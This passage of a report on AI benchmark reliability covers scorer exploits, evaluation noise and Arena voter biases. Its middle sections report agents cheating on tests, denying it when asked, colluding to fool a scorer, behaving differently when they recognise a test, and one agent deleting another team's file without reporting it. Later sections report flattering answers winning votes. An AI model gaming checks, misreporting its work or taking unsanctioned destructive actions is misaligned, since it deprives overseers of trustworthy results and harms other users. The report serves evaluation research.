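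| Loose text matching | The scorer accepts the right keywords in place of a right answer. |
| Gaps in the scoring rules | The agent can meet the conditions for a pass without doing the task. |
| Misplaced trust | The scorer relies on results that the agent could have altered. |
| Too many permissions | The agent has access that it does not need for the task. |

An agent that gave empty replies scored 38% on tau-bench because of a gap in the scoring rules. Some AI judges also rate a fixed answer, unrelated to the question, above other answers.

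Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to search a benchmark for these eight faults. BenchJack first works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then looks for the faults and writes a program to get the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only information and actions available to an agent during the test.

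BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The nine included SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because the tasks there vary more.

How many tasks a flaw affects matters more than how many flaws there are. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. An agent that can reach the scorer doesn't need a separate trick for each task. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main weakness was poor isolation, misplaced trust or both.

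### What models do without instructions to cheat

Wang and colleagues told BenchJack to look for exploits, so its near-perfect scores show that the benchmarks can be exploited, but do not mean that other models' published scores are false. To find out how often models cheat unprompted, researchers have to examine models' behavior during ordinary tests.

Cheating has inflated at least one published score. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues note that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' version history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

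In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, measured the effect more widely by running 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checking every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system. One model's score was about five times the share of tasks it solved without cheating.

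The strictest instructions against cheating listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often under instructions meant to prevent it.

Other audits have found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the US government's standards agency, that found it in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Such rates depend on the models, what the agents can reach and what the auditors count as cheating. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, found in its own test records that some agents had obtained solutions and some had gamed the scorer.

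Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and that most denied it when asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the task's limits or breaking an explicit rule. An AI monitor checked the records of each run for cheating and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the reported rates as minimum estimates.

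Records of long agent runs are difficult to check for cheating. In HackBench, a test from Meta, models must find the cheating commands in 169 records of agents doing AI research. Half of the records have over a million characters, and typically only one command in a record is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false accusations, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*.

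*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of shortcut use more reliable, but the count includes only the planted shortcuts.

The security company Gray Swan compares models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026 and tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

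The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Small differences in these rates mean little. Given the margin of error, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance cannot explain the gap between that and 50.9%. Readers also can't use the rates to work out how much to subtract from a model's score on another benchmark. Gray Swan counts any harmful shortcut as cheating, including ones like the deleted file that have nothing to do with a scoring program. The company says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

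The same model can cheat far more in some settings than in others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore underestimate cheating by agents working in teams.

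Models may also recognise that they are in a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together to fool a cybersecurity benchmark's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check their methods. Anthropic has investigated test recognition on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, according to the notes for Wilson (2026), *What I learned from cheating clankers*. Cheating rates in particular could be misleading, because a model that recognises a test for cheating might behave better in it than in ordinary use.

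### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions private protects against contamination and makes tuning harder. Gray Swan does this, as did Zhang and colleagues with GSM1k. Privacy is never complete, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to its servers. Zhang and colleagues relied on companies not to train on the questions, and held back a few extra problems in case the main set leaked.

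Outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes. Delayed publication is a compromise, and Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, but it only protects the first round of tests. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a set of questions about company reports, which the set's developer had kept off the web until publication. The paper warns that a new benchmark may be partly contaminated within a few months, which makes follow-up studies less reliable.

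Another option is to replace the questions regularly. LiveBench adds new problems every month from recent competitions and other sources, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). This makes the questions less likely to be in a model's training data, but it also makes scores from different months harder to compare. If one model scores 70% in March and another scores 75% in June, the second may be better or the June questions may be easier. Testing both models on the same questions would settle it, but the older model may no longer be available.

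Writing new questions of equal difficulty takes a lot of work, as GSM1k showed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes FLAME, a system that generates new questions automatically. To check for memorisation, its developers removed part of each question and asked three leading models to fill it in. The models succeeded much less often on FLAME's questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some parts correctly, and the developers think patterns in the questions explain this.

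Scores from before and after a whole benchmark is replaced can't be compared directly. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that combines benchmark scores into overall ratings, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. The rating kept its name but no longer measures quite the same thing.

Isolating the scorer means checking the agent's work in a separate environment that the agent cannot reach. In June 2026, DeepSWE's developers began copying each agent's finished code into a clean environment before testing it. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that overall scores and the order of the models stayed close to those of the first version, so isolation need not make results much less comparable across versions. DeepSWE also cuts off internet access, which stops agents from looking up solutions but makes the tasks less realistic, since programmers normally search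 the web. Neither measure helps if the model learned the answers in training.

Developers can also audit a benchmark before releasing it. Wang and colleagues offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for this. They also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks. After BenchJack found an exploit, a second coding agent changed the benchmark to block it, and BenchJack tried again.

One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit because their basic designs let the agent's work influence the scoring environment, and patches could not fix this.

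The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro, none of which had a fatal design flaw. Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks fell from nearly all to under 10% on each, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, and a stronger model might still find one. Wang and colleagues also used Claude Code both to attack and to repair the benchmarks, so the two agents may have overlooked the same faults.

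Audits also make scores harder to compare, because each repair changes the benchmark and older models need testing again. Publishing the results helps other developers check and fix their own benchmarks, but it also gives anyone who wants a false score a list of weaknesses to try.

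## What do human voters reward besides a correct answer?

Unlike a fixed scoring program, a voter on Arena can prefer an answer for any reason, including its length, layout or tone. Researchers can measure how much correctness counts by looking at votes on mathematics questions, because they can check afterwards which answers were right.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 135,634 votes that Arena collected between April and July 2025. Two AI models marked the responses to the 2,773 prompts that asked a mathematics question with one definite answer. The analysis covers the 2,143 prompts on which the two models agreed.

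In 23% of these cases one response was right and the other wrong, and users voted for the right one 74% of the time. They tended to choose the wrong one when the problem involved complex formulas or precise calculations with discount rates, taxes or square roots. In another 67% both responses were right, yet users still picked a winner 56% of the time, so qualities other than correctness decide many votes.

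### Errors that voters miss

People who ask a question often don't know the answer, and checking a fact takes more effort than noticing that an answer reads well. To measure how this affects ratings, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark 900 texts, such as news summaries and product descriptions, for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

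A second experiment tested the effect of a confident tone. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, and collected 1,500 answers. Crowdworkers marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported very different shares of answers with factual errors:

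| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, and the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The cautious answers had fewer real errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own marks were not a strictly unbiased standard. Even so, the crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers and less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

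Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied real votes from Arena's early months. They had GPT-4-Turbo rate more than 5,000 pairs of answers on 29 properties, such as clarity, friendliness, length and the number of errors. They then estimated how often an answer would win if it were better on one property and equal on all the others. An answer with fewer severe errors would win 62.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0%, which is no advantage, for minor errors. Users also disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits and liked answers that supported an opinion they had expressed.

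Both studies used models that are now old, and GPT-4-Turbo may have missed some errors and counted others that did not exist. The 2025 mathematics votes show that the basic problem remains. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but voters may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

### Style control

In 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared its answers with those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. LMSYS responded with a statistical adjustment called style control, described in *Does style matter?* (2024).

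Style control adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(a - b + s))

where s is the advantage that A gets from the style of its answer. If s is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. To calculate s, LMSYS compared the two answers on four features: length, number of headings, number of lists and amount of bold text. For each feature it took

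z = (A's amount - B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

and rescaled the result so that the features were comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 40 words is twice as long as one of 20, while answers of 520 and 500 words are about equally long, although the gap is 20 words in both cases. Each z then has a weight, and s is the sum of the weighted differences.

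A computer estimates the weights and the models' strengths together, again by maximum likelihood. It can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than their opponents', length gets a larger weight and the models' strengths account for less of their wins.

Suppose A's answers are one unit longer than B's on the rescaled measure, their formatting is the same, and A wins 60% of the votes. Without style control, a - b is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or 0.405, which is about 70 points on the Arena scale. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, and subtracting it leaves 0.156, or about 27 points. The adjusted scores imply that A would win about 54% of the votes if the answers were equally long.

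Length had by far the largest weight. The weights for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

### Features that style control leaves out

The adjustment removes only the effects of features on its list, and the first list did not include tone. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone, as rated by an AI model. One "very positive" answer opens by calling a question about an actor's dog "very specific and delightful". Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. This figure does not account for differences in strength between the models, but positive tone still had a small advantage after the adjustment. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the ranking, and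 Claude 3.7 rose.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government that works much like Arena. The votes covered 116 models. They measured the answers' vocabulary and sentence structure as well as length and formatting, and estimated how each feature changed the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) when one answer had one standard deviation more of it, a typical amount of variation.

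More varied vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds of winning a vote, bold text with 11.0% and greater length with 8.3%. Between two equally strong models, these figures correspond to winning about 54%, 53% and 52% of votes. The small effect of length is compatible with LMSYS's result because the two studies measured length differences in different ways. Longer answers also tend to have more bold text and lists, so neither study can cleanly separate these effects.

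*MedArena* (2026), which collects votes from clinicians, also adjusts for whether an answer cites sources. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French site, warns that users may favour the model that responds faster, and that some don't read both answers carefully. Adjusting for length or bold text would not correct for either problem.

The effects of style also vary with the length of the conversation and the type of model. In the French votes, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user had asked only one question, but only 3.1% higher odds when the conversation had continued. Users who continue may read more carefully or ask different kinds of questions. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

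### Is good style a bias?

Style control also risks discounting qualities that users are right to value. A recipe is easier to follow if the ingredients are in a list, and a longer answer may be more complete. LMSYS pointed out that working through a problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better. If strong models organise their answers well because they are good at explaining, style control removes part of that ability from their scores.

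If style control mostly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement when they compared the French ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability from Epoch AI. For 38 models, the rank correlation with the index was 0.717 before adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for length and language as well. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six individual benchmarks, although chance could explain all these differences.

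The adjusted ranking therefore has not been shown to measure ability better than the unadjusted one, though the two can differ greatly. On the French site's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Neither model was in the comparison with Epoch AI's index, so that comparison can't show which position is more accurate for either model.

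An experiment that gave voters the same content in different styles could help. In the meantime, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Arena publishes both for text, prompts with images, web search and documents. If a model's two ranks differ greatly, a customer can tell that its position depends heavily on style, but not whether that style is useful.

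### Agreement with the user

Voters may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them. Because a model should agree with a user who is right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used an AI grader to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it.

In 12,759 Arena conversations that contained a claim, voters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 28.4% of cases and the one that agreed less in 19.8%. The two answers agreed equally in the other 51.8%. The overall preference for agreement was 8.6 percentage points, but it was 14.2 points for valid factual claims, where agreement is usually appropriate, and 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

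In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, voters' preference for agreement was only 1.5 points overall and slightly negative, at -2.3, for invalid moral claims. The people, questions and instructions all differed from Arena's, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Voters could also have a weak preference for agreement on average but a strong one on the questions where people most need to hear that they are wrong.

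In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

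Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had standing instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had neither. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats falsehoods, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The version told to prioritize accuracy got 81.9% right, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

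The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on their emails. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with users often. The ratings were also a poor guide to results, since the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

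Each person in this study used only one version, so the ratings aren't votes between two answers. *PRISM-X* (2026), in which people ranked several answers, found that longer answers and more sycophantic answers were more likely to be ranked first. Specific answers also had an advantage, so people were rewarding a useful quality too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how user approval can mislead when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

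OpenAI trains its models by rating their answers on several measures and making highly rated answers more likely. The GPT‑4o update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main measure, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

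The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company released it because of their positive response, even though some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such problems even when user tests looked good.

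The trial could not easily have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, training on thumbs-up produces more flattery, which then counts as an improvement in a trial measured by thumbs-up. Arena also records what people like soon after reading an answer, before they know whether the advice was good. But its voters compare two anonymous answers, so this case does not prove that their votes would have the same effect.

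### Who votes and what they ask

An Arena ranking also depends on who uses the site. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that voting is voluntary, so the data come only from people who chose to visit Arena and then to vote. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in their data concerned programming and AI, far more than one would expect from the general public.

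The mix of prompt topics can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on programming and 45% of votes on everything else. If 30% of prompts are about programming, A wins 49.5% of all votes and ranks just below B. If half are, A wins 52.5% and ranks above B.

Real rankings also vary by topic. The ranking for home maintenance prompts had a rank correlation of over 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. The overall ranking could badly mislead someone choosing a model to clean up spreadsheets.

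Some prompts barely test a model. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 that contained only a greeting such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with about 73% across all the data. Users also asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" 205 times, with small changes in wording.

Arena has tried to reduce these problems. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter that limits votes on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. In September it began excluding users whose votes look arbitrary. In November it added separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, and one for expert-level prompts, which made up only 5.5% of all prompts. A lawyer can now consult a more relevant ranking, but its voters are still people who chose to visit the site.

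Voters in different places may also prefer different models. Across 49 models, the French site's raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.79 with Arena's overall ranking. Its correlation with Arena's ranking for French prompts was no higher, at 0.78 across 40 models, so language alone probably does not explain why the two sites disagree.

On political questions, a vote may reflect the user's own views. Jung and colleagues found 81 cases in which one answer took a side in a political or historical dispute, the other presented several views, and the user chose one over the other. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, which is within the range of chance. Strong preferences in both directions could still have cancelled out in the average, and a different group of voters might produce a different result.

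### When preference is the right measure

A benchmark should partly measure preference when people want advice, writing or a particular tone. Someone who asks for a wedding toast wants one they would be happy to give, and no answer key could identify it. If two toasts are equally accurate, the user's choice between them is useful evidence of quality.

Preferences that look superficial can depend sensibly on the task. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of votes, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. In the French votes, answers with bold text had higher odds of winning for advice and summaries, but no clear advantage for translations, where bold text would rarely help. The researchers sorted those tasks by keywords, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it is consistent with users rewarding formatting when it makes an answer easier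 to use.

The same applies to mathematics when both answers are correct. Jung and colleagues had an AI model label the style of the winning answers, and found that 50% were concise and 48% gave extra explanation, so voters did not simply prefer the longer answer. A student may want every step while an engineer wants only the result, and each is the best judge of how much explanation helps.

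## Which kind of score can be reproduced?

The person who has to give a wedding toast is the best judge of a model's draft, but a ranking built from such judgments is useful only if repeating the measurement would produce much the same ranking. This requirement, called reliability, also applies to automatic scores. Anyone with the questions, the scoring program and access to the model can rerun an automatic test to check its result. Outsiders can't repeat Arena's measurement and can at most recalculate its ranking from the votes the site has published.

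### Chance error in an automatic score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions its developers could have chosen, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For tests that mark each answer right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates the standard error as

SE = sqrt(p(1-p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks, 0.8 × 0.2 / 500 is 0.00032. The square root of that is 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. With 5,000 tasks it would still extend 1.1 points either way, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

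Suppose a second model scores 77% on the same 500 tasks. If we combine the two standard errors as though the models had been tested on different tasks, the interval around the 3-point difference extends 5.1 points either way. This overstates the uncertainty, because a sample with more easy tasks would raise both models' scores. Miller recommends subtracting one model's marks from the other's task by task. If the marks have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to 3.6 points either way. The 3-point lead could still be due to chance, but a 4-point lead probably would not be.

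The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, are 250 problems, each given in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in German will often fail it in French. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so the 3.5-point interval may be too narrow there too.

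### Rerunning an automatic test

An outsider who reruns a benchmark uses the same questions, so the choice of questions adds no error to the comparison. The model's answers can still change because language models generate each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two agent programs and two temperatures. It ran every combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

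Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model's output the same every time, did not remove the variation, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computer's calculations. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), but then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second passed.

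Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being tested, which is why Miller advises against adjusting it to reduce noise. DeepSWE-preview, a programming model (not the DeepSWE benchmark), scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

Averaging several runs is safer than relying on one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of their data, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. One run of each is enough to detect a 10-point improvement.

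The spread on a single task can be far larger. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent attempted the same task three times from the same starting point, and its scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1.

An outsider also needs to know how a developer counted repeated attempts, because a model can have several correct scores that differ widely. Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt. It solved 76.2% at least once in five attempts, but only 49.1% all five times.

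Changes in the set-up may add to this variation. Epoch AI looked at four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Runs with a single set-up varied about as much, so the wording may have made no difference.

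The software around an agent, which gives it tools and instructions, matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing this software shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

Results for open models also depend on which company hosts them. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in its comparison. In another case, the requested reasoning level never reached the host, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. An outsider could easily mistake such faults for weaknesses of the model.

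The computing resources available to an agent can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the agent could try approaches that had been impossible with fewer resources.

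In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of standard tools. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before they write any code. Other agents write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the task favours agents that use few resources or agents that make good use of plentiful ones.

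The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, though it did not measure this. It advises readers to be sceptical of gaps under 3 points unless they know the set-ups matched.

Even so, outsiders often get scores similar to those developers report. Epoch AI ran GPQA independently on models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of its scores closely matched the developers' own. GPQA is simple to run, so this may not hold for tests of agents.

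Rankings can also stay largely the same when scores change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and repaired them. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, so scores from the old and new versions should not be compared, but the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.958.

Developers can remove some of the variation once they know its cause. Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's method and sets time, processor and memory limits loose enough not to affect the results. Timeouts and errors were less common than in version 3.0.

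### How many votes separate two models?

Votes also have chance error, and the same formula applies. If users compare two evenly matched models 500 times, the 95% interval for the win rate extends 4.4 percentage points either way. That is about 30 points on the Arena scale, twice the gap between first and tenth place in early September 2026.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives these figures from the overall list for 31 August to 6 September:

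| Rank | Model | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1,492 ± 5 | 24,064 |

The first two models are 2 points apart. The expected win rate of the leader is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(-2/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.98855) = 0.5029

or about 50.3%. To tell this from an even split, the 95% interval has to be narrower than the difference of 0.0029. Near an even split, the standard error of a win rate is 0.5/sqrt(n), so we need

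1.96 × 0.5 / sqrt(n) = 0.00288

n = (0.98 / 0.00288)² ≈ 116,000

That is more direct votes between these two models than their combined total against all opponents.

For the 15-point gap between first and tenth place, the expected win rate is 52.16%, and the same calculation gives (0.98 / 0.0216)², or about 2,100 votes. Ties don't count towards either total. Both totals are minimums, because if the true gap were exactly 2 points, about half of all samples of 116,000 votes would still fail to show it. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would take about twice as many votes, roughly 237,000 for the 2-point gap and 4,200 for the 15-point gap.

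Arena's Bradley-Terry model compares two models using both the direct votes between them and their results against other opponents. The published margins of error for first and second place are 5 and 4 points. If we treat the errors as independent, the margin for the difference is sqrt(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points, so first place's 2-point lead could easily be chance. IT之家 tells its readers to treat such models as tied. The margin for the difference between first and tenth is about 7 points, so that 15-point lead is probably real, though small.

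### Why nobody can rerun an arena

In August 2024, LMSYS released a record of 1.8 million votes so that others could reproduce its leaderboard. Anyone can use the record to check the calculation, but not to find out whether a second set of votes would give the same ranking. New votes would come from different users asking different questions, and newer models have replaced many of the old opponents. Companies have also withdrawn some of the original models, so no one can collect new votes on them.

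People's standards change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from LMSYS's record between models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

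Harder prompts or a different group of users probably don't explain the rise, because Chen and colleagues still found it after adjusting for the language and difficulty of the prompts, and when they followed the same voters over time. However, they identified voters by a code derived from their internet address, which people can share or change. The record also didn't contain the text of the prompts, so the adjustment could have missed some change in what people asked. The most likely explanation is still that people who had used better models expected more.

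The order of the models was much more stable. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the share won by the stronger model of each pair showed no trend. Marks out of ten would have changed in meaning between 2023 and 2024, while preferences between the same two models apparently did not, which supports Arena's choice to ask for comparisons.

The gap between two models' scores can change even if their order does not. Suppose the stronger model wins 64% of the votes that pick a winner, and a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side. If 15.5% of all votes are "both are bad", the gap is about 84 points. If that share rises to 23.3%, the gap falls to about 76 points, even though the stronger model still wins 64% of the votes that pick a winner.

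Removing a model affects the others too, because their scores depend partly on their results against it. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed the most influential of the 64 models in an early set of Arena votes, which had taken part in 6.2% of the comparisons. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places, but most of the ranking stayed intact, with only about 1.5% of all pairs swapping order. Automatic scores don't have this problem, because a model's accuracy on MMLU doesn't depend on which other models take the test.

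### A first place that depends on two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the whole ranking to check the result.

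In an early set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were surprising defeats for GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and the other to a model that ranked 45th.

Other sets of comparisons were less fragile:

| Comparisons | Judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
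|---|---|---|---|
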